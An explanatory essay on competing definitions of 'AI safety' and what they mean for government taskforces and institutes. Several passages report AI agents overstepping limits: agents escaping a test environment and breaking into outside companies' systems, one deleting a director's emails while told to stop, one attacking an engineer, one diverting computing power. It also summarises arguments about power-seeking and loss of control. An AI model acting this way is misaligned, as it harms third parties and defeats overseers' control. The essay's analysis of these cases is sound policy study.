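# What "AI Safety" Means, and Why the Disagreement Matters for Taskforces, Institutes and Safety Leaders

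## The term "AI safety" and the public bodies that bear it

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since 2023, governments have founded taskforces and institutes to do this work and appointed people to lead them, first in the United Kingdom and the United States, then in Japan, Singapore, Canada and elsewhere. They did so without agreeing on which harms the term covers. Some people mean very large harms from advanced AI, such as a mass-casualty attack or the loss of human control over a system (the catastrophic view). Others mean any harm AI causes, from a biased loan decision upwards (the all-harms view). Some want public bodies to work on national security and crime and to drop the word "safety" (the security view), and some think a body with clear tasks does not need a shared definition (the no-definition view).

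In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found no consensus on what counts as AI safety research. They were writing about an academic field, where the definition affects which projects get priority and which experts politicians listen to. For a public body, the definition also affects what it spends public money on and how others might later judge whether it did its job.

### How the term reached government

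The term "AI safety" comes from a small circle of researchers who worried about machines more capable than people. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a discipline of "AI safety engineering" in 2011, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the worry to a wider public. Harding and Kirk-Giannini hold that the term has been understood to concern catastrophic risk since it was coined. They cite the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early organisation in the field, which argued that a system will probably come into catastrophic conflict with people if its assigned goals leave out part of what they want.

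Many AI researchers had no patience with this. The White House held four symposia on AI in 2016, and in *Transcript* (2016), an interview for the Future of Life Institute, Ariel Conn remarked that speakers often insisted the talks should deal only with short-term issues.

That same summer, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) offered a way to avoid the quarrel. It focused on accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from the poor design of a machine-learning system (one that learns from data or from trial and error). In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion hypothetical and speculative. *Concrete Problems* used everyday examples.

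Most of the examples concern a robot that cleans an office. Its designer may give it the wrong goal. A robot rewarded only for cleaning may knock over a vase because that is quicker, and one rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision. The goal may instead be right but impractical to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask the owner about every object. Even with the right goal, the robot may learn badly. It may try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or carry habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous.

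This definition sorts harms by cause rather than size, so a broken vase and a wrecked power station both count as accidents. Amodei and colleagues supported work on privacy, security and fairness but treated these as other classes of problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the paper as an example of something close to the all-harms view, but that is hard to reconcile with this division, because unfair treatment is also a harm. The paper does not fit the catastrophic view either. Amodei and colleagues thought that accidents could be discussed without invoking superintelligent machines, and that discussion of such machines tended to become imprecise.

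*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) described AI safety as a nascent research community, with workshops at the big AI conferences but no independent conference. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the second day, its Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, according to the government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The United States founded an institute of the same name that week. *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, cites a suggestion from a forthcoming paper that AI safety is a community and not a concept. If that is right, governments adopted a community and its vocabulary without anyone having to define the term first.

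The lack of a fixed meaning was no secret. Two months before the summit Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that AI safety "is not an established term". They listed four kinds of harm that it could reasonably cover:

- accidents, such as a self-driving car crash or discrimination by a system that sifts job applications;
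- misuse, such as deliberate misinformation;
- harms in the supply chain, such as poor working conditions or damage to the environment;
- structural harms, such as the concentration of economic power in a few companies.

As host, the UK government conceded in its summit guidance, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), that the term "AI safety" had no universally agreed definition. It proposed one that covered harm of any type to anyone, but in the same document it focused the summit mainly on misuse and loss of control, and left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other national and international processes. The government saw no contradiction between the broad definition and the narrower programme, because it based the programme on a view of which forum should handle which issues.

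By 2024, the term had broadened to cover concerns from human extinction to complaints that image generators lacked diversity, according to Albergotti's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction for many years, told Albergotti that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans with it should have different names. Legislators also had to choose which meaning to use. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* contrasts a definition drawn from safety science, which includes discrimination, with California's bill SB 1047, whose drafters aimed mainly at mass casualties and very large financial damage.

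### Frontier, near-term, catastrophic, safety, security

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. That level rises as the technology improves, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026. Davies and Birtwistle pointed out that there was no agreed test for whether a model qualifies, and that some people in the industry claimed no model then in use did. Related terms are no better defined. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collects 101 definitions for 69 terms that writers have coined for advanced AI, and notes that people often use "frontier AI", "foundation model" and "generative AI" interchangeably.

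Near-term harm is harm that AI systems in use already cause, such as discrimination, fraud or loss of privacy. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. The two can overlap, although people often treat them as opposites, because a system in use today could in principle cause a catastrophe. The evidence for them differs. Davies and Birtwistle counted bias among the well-evidenced harms and described claims of existential risk as difficult or impossible to prove.

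In ordinary English, "safety" means protection from accidents and faults, while "security" means protection from attack. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) illustrates the difference with aviation safety, which deals with faulty aircraft, and airport security, which deals with possible attackers. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) explains that safety engineers distinguish the two by intent, treating unintended harm as an accident or incident and malicious harm as a security event.

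Governments have not kept to this rule. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, defined AI safety to include deliberate harm, and AI security as the protection of AI systems from attack. Under those definitions, a terrorist who gets help from a model is a safety problem, while a thief who steals the model is a security problem. When the institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, "security" had a wider meaning. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* described a turn towards crime and other security threats that use AI, which would put the terrorist under security as well.

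### Taskforces, institutes, leaders and mandates

A taskforce is a temporary government body that advises or acts on one matter. An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI models, usually without power to regulate. The European Union's AI Office is an exception. It belongs to the same international network as the institutes, but can demand information from companies that supply general-purpose models and fine those that break the rules. A safety leader heads AI safety work in a government body or, by extension, a company. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British taskforce and then the institute that grew out of it, is an early example.

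A body's mandate is what its founders tell it to do, and it has six parts. The scope is the range of systems and harms the body deals with. Its tasks are what it does about them, such as testing models or advising ministers, and its powers are what it can make others do. Its budget covers money, staff and computing. The measure of success is the result that would show an outsider whether the body had done well. The sixth part is whom the body answers to, such as a minister or a legislature. The words "AI safety" in a body's title relate directly to its scope and only indirectly to the other parts.

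The mandate in the British founding paper was uneven. The UK government defined the institute's scope as the most advanced AI, plus any narrow system (one built for a single task) with a high potential for harm. It asked the institute to evaluate models, do basic research and pass information between companies, governments and the public, but gave it almost no powers. The institute was not a regulator, would not decide whether a company could release a model, and relied on companies to give it access. The government was fairly exact about money. It promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much.

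The paper set no measure of success. The institute's mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and it is hard to count surprises that did not happen. The only indication of accountability is that the science secretary signed the foreword and presented the paper to Parliament.

### The argument from the missing definition

The complaint that such bodies lack a clear mandate because nobody has defined AI safety rests on an argument with three premises.

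1. A public body must decide what falls within its scope.
2. Its title names AI safety, and people disagree about what AI safety covers.
3. Nothing else in its founding documents settles the disagreement.
4. Therefore its mandate is unclear.

No public body can test every system for every harm, so each has to choose which systems to test and for which harms. The history above confirms that people disagree about what "AI safety" means. The premise most open to doubt is that nothing else in the founding documents settles the matter.

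The British institute had a definition of AI safety from the start. The UK government's founding paper for the institute ends with a list of definitions, which describes AI safety as the "understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI". These harms can be deliberate or accidental, can affect individuals or the whole world, and can be physical, psychological, social or economic. This is the all-harms view. The government called it a working definition and admitted that others disagreed, but the institute needed a definition only for its own use.

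A weaker form of the premise still holds. The same paper names four areas for early testing: capabilities that could help criminals and weapon-makers, effects on society such as bias, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control. The government did not rank them, and it expected the list to grow. A director with staff for one more project can tell from the definition that all four count, but not which should come first. Goal ambiguity is the room that an organisation's stated goals leave for different readings of what it should do, and it remains here even though the government has defined its terms.

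The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. Scope is only one of the mandate's six parts, so a body with an unclear scope may still have clear tasks, powers and budget. A body can also know exactly which harms it covers and still have an unclear mandate if nobody has said what counts as success.

Some people do think a shared definition has to come first. Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote in March 2024 that fast and lasting progress was unlikely until people agreed on what counts as a safe use of AI. He proposes the definition "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". He wants this to cover bias as well as physical accidents, and wants people who work on AI to use the methods engineers already apply in hospitals, cars and aircraft.

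Habli gives no example of a public body that failed because it lacked a definition, so his claim about progress is a judgement rather than a finding. His definition also shifts the dispute to the word "unacceptable", and he says acceptability is a social question that the people at risk or their representatives should help decide. Two institutes could therefore adopt his wording and still do quite different work. The Ada Lovelace Institute seems to have drawn a similar lesson by August 2025. One of the tests it set for a future British law on AI was who decides what "safe AI" means, as MLex reported in *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

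### Three test cases

Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to choose which benefit claims to investigate, and the system wrongly flags one group of claimants far more often than others. Suppose, separately, that a frontier model gives a person with no laboratory training enough help to make a dangerous pathogen. A third case actually happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions on their own, when the agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

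| Case | Catastrophic view | All-harms view | Security view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased benefits-fraud detector | Out of scope: grave for claimants, but not harm on a very large scale | In scope; doubtful if the body deals only with frontier models | Out of scope: the fraud is a crime, the bias is not |
| Model that helps a novice make a pathogen | In scope if the result could be mass casualties | In scope | In scope |
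| Agent that leaves its test environment | In scope as a sign of lost control; doubtful if little harm could follow | In scope | Doubtful: there may be a break-in with no hostile person behind it |

The pathogen is in scope on every view except those with strict rules about intent, so a body can start work on it without settling the disagreement. Under the 2016 definition a deliberate attack is not an accident, and Habli's rule classes it as a security event. Yet every government institute with "safety" in its name would have expected to deal with it.

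The views differ most on the fraud detector, which is a hard case even for people who want a broad definition. *Risk of What?* (2025), a preprint on the meaning of harm, says that engineers in system safety have for decades worked to reduce physical harm to people, property and the environment. It would add non-physical harm for AI, but cautions against adding systemic harm, the kind that reinforces existing disadvantage across a society. A family that loses its income because of a false flag has suffered a non-physical harm. If the flags also repeat an old pattern of suspicion against one group, the harm is systemic too, and the preprint's definition would cover only part of the case. The British founding paper does not settle the case either, because a fraud detector is a narrow system and somebody would have to judge whether its potential for harm was "high".

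The case of the escaped agents involves both safety and security. Nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face, so by Habli's rule it was an accident. For Hugging Face it was an intrusion, and the company had to find and shut out the intruder much as it would a criminal gang. A security body that only takes cases with a human enemy would have to leave this one to someone else. A body that takes any serious break-in would be doing what people who hold the catastrophic view call safety work, because an agent that escapes its controls is what they fear most.

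## The view that AI safety means preventing catastrophe

The best-known holders of the catastrophic view worry more about AI systems themselves than about people misusing them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini set out the usual reasoning. Developers are building systems that pursue long-term goals with less and less human supervision. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a capable system will tend to gather them. Researchers have also seen simpler systems learn goals their designers did not intend. A very capable system with the wrong goal would therefore compete with people for resources and control, and it might win.

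Harding and Kirk-Giannini also collect statements by people who hold this view. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that sufficiently advanced systems may "threaten the survival of the human species, or lead to our permanent disempowerment". Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, feared in 2020 that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Hendrycks and colleagues gave a milder definition in 2021, which requires only an emphasis on long-term and extreme risks. So the view has a strict version, in which AI safety covers only catastrophe, and a loose one, in which catastrophe comes first. An institute with spare staff could look at the biased fraud detector under the loose version, but not under the strict one.

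### What its holders have said since 2025

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported it. In June 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, warned about AI that improves itself. The institute's head, Anthony Aguirre, replied in *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks* (2026) that the world was approaching "a runaway to superintelligence that could threaten our shared human future".

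By then, people who held this view could point to incidents. In March 2026, an article in Fortune (2026) described three that had happened within three weeks. One agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, another deleted a Meta safety director's emails while she told it to stop, and a third diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The article declared that the debate about whether AI could go rogue was over. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, the Future of Life Institute's newsletter (2026) called it loss of control, the latest in a worrying series, and stressed that nobody had asked for the attack. Anthropic then checked its own systems and admitted that its models had broken into three outside organisations, the Malaysian newspaper The Star reported in *When AI goes rogue* (2026).

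These incidents support one step in the reasoning, because agents took serious actions that nobody had asked for. They are much weaker evidence for the last step, that people could permanently lose control. None caused harm on a very large scale. Three anecdotes in three weeks also don't show how often such incidents happen, because nobody has compared them with the number of agents in use.

### Different problems, different names

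In March 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained to Albergotti that extinction and unfair bank loans should not share a name, partly because he thought it "usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Aguirre similarly told Albergotti that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes, and people worried about openly released models should talk about those.

The methods do differ. An auditor checking a fraud detector for bias uses the office's own records to compare how often it wrongly flags each group of claimants. A tester checking whether an agent would escape has to build a test environment for it to escape from, because there are no past catastrophes to count and the tester can't wait for one. Someone who is good at auditing for bias may therefore be no good at testing for escape.

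This is a good argument for separate names, but it doesn't show that "AI safety" should be the name for preventing catastrophe. Aguirre seemed ready to give up the word, guessing that "safety" had reached its widest use and that people would soon turn to other adjectives. Some of Yudkowsky's allies had already turned to other terms. In March 2023 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website carried a post about "AI notkilleveryoneism", with "alignment" in brackets as a gloss (MIRI, 2023). Others speak of "AI existential safety". A founding research director of the British institute, who uses a shortened form of that term, explains in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that people popularised it to stop "AI safety" from being diluted.

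People who hold this view sometimes speak as if AI safety originally meant preventing catastrophe and everything else was added later. Academic work on the history of the word "safety" only partly supports them. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety" in AI has expanded to cover both less severe harms and new kinds of harm. But they start from safety science, the discipline behind safer aircraft and factories, and by that standard human extinction caused by a machine is itself a new kind of harm.

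### Harm that nobody could undo

The case for a dedicated body rests mostly on the scale of the possible loss. *AI governance and epistemic community theory*, from the Australian National University's RegNet, bases the argument on expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Many researchers think superintelligent AI will probably arrive this century and could plausibly destroy or permanently disempower humanity. On this argument, even a government that doubts them should act as if they were broadly right, because the loss would be so great.

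If AI had, to take a made-up figure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected death toll would be eight million. An institute that reduced that risk by a hundredth would save 80,000 lives in expectation, far more than most public bodies can hope to save.

The result depends on the probability of the catastrophe and the share of it that the institute could remove. Nobody can measure either number, so a sceptic can make either as small as they like. Shazeda Ahmed, a social scientist who studies the AI safety community, complained on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the community's leading figures never have to say what the world loses if they are wrong. She listed money, resources, time and careers.

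The point about irreversibility doesn't depend on a precise figure. Air-safety regulators investigate crashes to make later flights safer. After a permanent loss of control over AI, nobody could apply the lessons, so any useful work has to be done beforehand. An institute that aims to prevent such a loss will therefore always act on disputed evidence.

### Who else would do the work

Albergotti argued that no single agency could deal with every effect of AI. He drew a comparison with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm. Nobody expects it also to prevent discrimination at work, retrain people who lose their jobs, check that products are safe and cut carbon emissions. Other agencies handle discrimination, product safety and pollution, and they keep those duties when the employer or manufacturer uses AI. The British government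 had reasoned similarly before its 2023 summit, leaving bias and misinformation to other processes.

People who hold this view also argue that no regulator is dedicated to loss of control. If a bank's model refuses loans to one ethnic group, the bank is breaking an existing law and people can complain to an agency. But most AI safety institutes need a company's consent to investigate whether its AI agent might escape.

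That gap is real, though the European Union's AI Office has narrowed it since 2023 through its powers over general-purpose models. The other half of the argument is weaker, because an agency may have a legal duty to prevent discrimination but no staff who can test a model for it. If the fraud detector wrongly flags a claimant, a regulator that can't examine the software can do little to help. An AI safety institute might be the only public body with the right staff, and it could lend them without taking over the regulator's job.

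### Bias, speech and party politics

Albergotti wrote just after a committee that advised the White House on AI had held a panel on what "AI safety" should include. One attendee told him of a worry that a broad definition would group content moderation, a political issue, with the nonpolitical issue of bioweapons. Conservatives might then come to see "AI safety" as "woke AI". Google's Gemini model had recently drawn America's founding fathers as Black, and advocates feared that such episodes would hurt the whole movement.

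In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a former research director writes that the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry tied AI safety to "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. This was easier because early safety work on language models had largely targeted racial and gender bias. The writer is unsure how well the tactic worked but attributes to it some of the rebranding of AI safety as "AI security".

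There is less agreement on who widened the term. Yudkowsky guessed that AI bias researchers, most of whom he thought scornful of extinction risk, were broadening any term used for efforts to prevent extinction in order to kill those efforts. According to the former research director, people on Yudkowsky's own side widened it around 2015 to make their worry respectable by linking it to problems such as self-driving car crashes. Both could be partly right, since extending the term to car crashes is different from extending it to biased loan decisions. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Albergotti that the term had always been broad and that the British institute had tried to narrow it.

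Nelson also doubted that the wider concerns were partisan. She named young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and surveillance of workers, and said these concerns had some support in both parties. Concern about bias has also become harder to assign to one party, because later studies found language models biased against conservatives.

People who hold this view don't always follow their own advice to keep labels narrow. The announcement of the 2025 call for a ban, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, lists job losses and harm to civil liberties first and extinction last. Axios' *First look* (July 2026) described an essay that urged the world's major powers to agree on a verified slowdown and listed concentrated power and massive job loss as safety problems beside loss of control. A long list exposes a campaign to more political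 disputes, but it also wins supporters who aren't worried about extinction.

### Who belongs to the field

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal First Monday, treats the field as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. It analyses four of the community's activities: web forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed began her research in 2022, while she was at Princeton and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire whose exchange FTX later went bankrupt, was giving large sums to AI safety through his Future Fund. She and her co-authors started with the fund's grants and then broadened their research.

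They trace the community to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the far future. On Overthink, Ahmed said that most members had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from physics and philosophy. Many work for technology companies. They tend to have read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Most of the people she interviewed struck her as earnest, and not all of them called themselves effective altruists or longtermists.

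The paper opens with an imagined student to show how the ideas spread. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the web forums and takes a job building language models. She notices only later how far the same community shapes what companies and policymakers think. The careers site 80,000 Hours helps people follow this path by listing jobs that it says can reduce the risk of extinction. Much of the research appears on forums without peer review, so others can build on it within days. Grants also draw in people from outside the community. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the Future Fund had paid for some computer science professors to skip a term's teaching, and that the professors saw it as an ordinary grant.

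Ahmed is an open critic of the community, and the study is interpretive. It describes in detail how people enter the field but doesn't measure how much government policy came from them. Showing how the community's ideas spread also doesn't settle whether they are true. Ahmed and her co-authors chose not to examine parallel groups, such as AI ethics researchers, in depth, so they can't say whether AI safety is more closed than its rivals.

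Ahmed said on Overthink that the community defines AI safety so loosely that its members struggle to name any measurable sign that a system has become safer. A public institute focused on preventing catastrophe would have the same trouble specifying a measure of success in its mandate.

### Work on today's models

Much of the field's everyday work isn't specific to catastrophe. Developers train chatbots on people's judgements of which answers are better, and filter hateful or dangerous text out of the training data. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model, which could help show whether it is deceiving its users or treating job applicants unfairly. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report on research priorities from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, lists loss-of-control risk as one of five topics under risk assessment, alongside system evaluations and downstream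 effects. If most of the work serves several purposes, it seems odd to define the field by just one.

Defenders can reply that present systems are the only ones available to test. In one research design, a present system stands in for a future one. Researchers choose a subject in which a model knows more than a layperson but less than an expert. The layperson supervises the model using a new technique, and the expert checks the results. If the results are good, the technique may also work on a future model that knows more than any expert. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI: AI Safety as a Space between Fields*, a 2026 sociology paper, describes a similar pattern across technical experiments, in which researchers use stress tests and small-scale models of a danger to make speculative risks tangible.

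This explains why an institute worried about extinction might work on ordinary chatbots, but it doesn't make the strict version of the view workable. If purpose alone makes a project AI safety, two teams could run the same test and only one of them would be doing AI safety. A minister with a list of the institute's projects could not tell which. The loose version is still workable, because an institute can use the risk of catastrophe to decide which tests to run first.

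The escapes of 2026 also give people less reason to treat catastrophic risk as a problem of the future. An institute can now study loss of control in systems that companies already run, and the harm from a single case may be modest.

### Which experts governments hear

Harding and Kirk-Giannini noted that a definition also affects which experts politicians listen to. If AI safety means preventing catastrophe, a researcher who has spent ten years studying wrongly flagged benefit claims is not an AI safety expert, and a government that wants advice on AI safety may never call her. Ahmed and colleagues report that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic had turned to the AI safety community for solutions. Jacob Metcalf, of the research institute Data & Society, told Hendrix that groups linked to effective altruism and longtermism were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress.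 He asked which other views might have been heard without them.

Some of the field's critics take its fears seriously. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, and that they may have lost some of academia's strengths when they left its baggage behind.

Nevo, of the Meselson Center at the research organisation RAND, told VentureBeat for *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* that until recently effective altruists were one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so it is no surprise that people with long experience have ties to them. That is a fair account of how the ties arose, but it is less convincing as more people enter the field, and it doesn't address selection. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely has little reason to join a field devoted to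 preventing it. A minister who asks people in that field how likely catastrophe is will therefore hear mostly from those who were worried before they joined.

How a body defines AI safety determines which experts it chooses, and a definition built around bias would tend to leave out people who worry about extinction. A body can address this in how it hires and checks its advisers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code under which researchers would document their work, share it publicly and disclose the results of adversarial tests, so that outsiders could challenge their claims. The British institute had some variety of views from the start. One of its founding research directors belonged to the community that fears extinction. The other, Yarin Gal, said that he worked on AI safety, though not on the part of it concerned with existential risk.

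## The view that AI safety covers every harm from AI

On the all-harms view, someone who has spent ten years studying wrongly flagged benefit claims is an AI safety expert, and governments seeking advice on AI safety should consult her. The view had official support early on. Tech Policy Press noted that the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) dealt with discrimination and bias under its first principle, "Safe and Effective Systems". It also reported that US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke on the first day of the Bletchley summit of "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals.

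The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the most careful argument for the view. They wrote about a research field, so their argument needs some adapting before it can guide a public body.

### A definition for a research field

On their definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI systems. The size and timing of the harm don't affect whether the project counts.

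Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that many AI safety researchers would agree with this if asked, but they think the field works by a narrower definition. They explain the mismatch with the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a manifest concept, which people believe they are using, and an operative concept, which governs how they apply the word. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, opens with a broad definition and then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk.

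They reject two narrower definitions. One is the catastrophic view, and the other treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards, estimates how likely each one is and recommends ways to reduce the risk. Engineers also aim to prevent harm, so this second definition is narrower than theirs only if it also requires a project to use engineering methods. That requirement would exclude philosophical work on whether an intelligent agent would have reason to seek power, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. The objection doesn't apply to Habli's milder advice that people who work on AI should borrow engineers' methods.

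Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose between the three definitions by asking which concept of AI safety would be best to have. They test each definition on whether it explains why the field's main projects belong together and whether it helps to reduce the harm AI causes.

### Does it hold the field together?

On the first test, they argue that large and small harms often have the same cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both, so a researcher who studies only the instructions misses part of the explanation. Some catastrophes are also larger versions of familiar harms. Misinformation researchers, for example, already study how AI can undermine elections, which on a large enough scale could permanently deprive people of political power. They argue that a definition even broader than theirs would fail the test because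 it would admit projects with no common aim.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed published research. They searched the academic databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and a term for some stage in a system's life, from design to removal. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They screened titles and abstracts, then full texts, and were left with 383 papers after dropping those that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety motive or applied only to one narrow use.

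They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that performs badly because some of its training examples were mislabelled. The second largest dealt with lack of monitoring, which includes models whose workings nobody can inspect, and the third with designers who had misunderstood the purpose of their system. The smallest group covered undesirable behaviour, such as agents that rewrite their own code or resist correction, and included the papers that directly discuss existential risk.

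Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and power stations. They fear that equating it with preventing existential risk will shut out researchers, mislead the public and turn people who doubt that risk against safety measures in general.

The review supports the all-harms view less than it first seems to. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that it left out the online forums where people worried about extinction publish much of their work. They also searched for "robust", which brings in a great many papers on noisy data, but not for "fair", "bias" or "discrimination", and discrimination is not one of their eight types of risk. A paper on the biased fraud detector would have been included only if it used one of the search words, and even then might have been excluded as too narrow. The review shows that peer-reviewed work on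 AI safety extends well beyond catastrophe, but mostly into reliability, which fits the engineering definition at least as well as the broad one.

A follow-up study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), did include work on bias. It compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers, and found that both groups of researchers worried about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, but often approached these problems differently. For example, ethics researchers wanted explanations that a person turned down by an automated system could act on, while safety researchers wanted to understand a model's internal computations so that they could monitor and control it. One author did all the labelling, from titles and abstracts alone, so the categories are rough. Still, the pattern suggests that Harding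 and Kirk-Giannini are right about shared problems, and that people working on the same problem may need different skills.

### Three research communities

For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. In the Safe Scenario, people rank projects only by how much harm each can be expected to prevent, and governments choose which experts to consult by what those experts know about preventing harm. In the Catastrophic Scenario, people count only catastrophic harm from future systems. In the Engineering Scenario, people count every harm, but only for projects that use engineering methods.

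They argue that the first community would prevent the most harm, because the other two exclude some useful projects and experts before considering their merits. They add that work on existing systems is easier to do and assess. A company could also use the catastrophic definition to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

They conclude that researchers should present work on bias and work on catastrophe at the same conferences, and that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give the further reason that when two groups divide the work neatly between them, problems that involve both can go unexamined.

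People who fear extinction will worry that work on preventing catastrophe would lose priority in the Safe Scenario. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. They suspect that it doesn't, in which case putting it first makes people less safe.

The reply is correct if people can tell which projects prevent more harm, but in practice they have to guess. If work on existing systems is easier to assess, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini say, cautious funders will tend to prefer it, and work on preventing catastrophe could get less money even where it would do more good. Setting aside some money for that work might then correct a bias in how funders rank projects.

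The error could also go the other way. According to the expected-value argument for the catastrophic view, slightly reducing a small risk of extinction can do more good than any audit of a fraud detector. A community that accepted the broad definition and ranked its projects by expected harm could end up with the same list as people who hold the catastrophic view. That depends on the probabilities, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini state a suspicion about these but don't argue for it.

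The comparison also combines a definition with a rule for ranking projects, and its result depends mostly on the rule. A community could adopt the broad definition and still fund whatever was fashionable.

### One budget, unlike harms

The director of a public body who uses the broad definition also needs a rule for what to leave out. Like the British institute's unranked list, the definition includes both the biased fraud detector and the model that helps a novice make a pathogen. The body has one budget, so whatever she turns down may not happen at all. In a research field, thousands of people choose their own projects, and if one funder turns a project down, another may take it.

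Suppose she can fund only one of two projects (the figures are invented). An audit of the fraud detector would save 2,000 families a year from wrongly losing their benefits. A test of the model would reduce the chance of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people by one in 100,000, saving one life in expectation. To rank the projects by harm prevented, she has to decide how many families' lost income is as bad as one death. She can't learn that from more research on either system. Some people would say that no number of lost payments equals a death, and others that 2,000 families in hardship obviously matter more than a tiny change in a tiny risk.

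Ranking is still possible, since governments compare unlike things whenever they divide money between hospitals and schools. But ministers make those choices and answer to voters for them, whereas a scientist who runs a testing laboratory has no special authority to say what a lost income is worth. A minister could instead fix the shares in advance, say two-thirds for loss of control and weapons and one-third for systems used in public services, and let the staff rank projects within each share. Either way, someone has to set the rule, because the definition doesn't include one.

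### What advisers told the American institute

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advised the US president, had to consider a public body directly. On 5 March 2024 it heard two panels on AI safety, whose 15 experts included staff of OpenAI and DeepMind, a former US National Cyber Director, a journalist and several computer scientists. The committee's members included people from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, a co-founder of Anthropic and the head of a trade-union technology institute.

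NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (May 2024) called AI safety "expansive" and said it should cover weak systems as well as powerful ones, near-term and long-term risks, and bias as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The committee distinguished harm caused by technical errors from harm that occurs without them. A self-driving car that doesn't recognise a dark-skinned pedestrian has made an error, but a language model that writes a convincing phishing email may be working perfectly. The committee also cited the 1907 Quebec Bridge collapse and the Chernobyl disaster as failures of organisations as well as technology.

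The committee found methods for evaluating AI underdeveloped and called the evidence for potentially catastrophic risks "for now, largely speculative". Two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The committee also thought testers were measuring the wrong things, citing a count in which 86 per cent of evaluations of generative AI measured what a system could do rather than how people used it or how it affected society.

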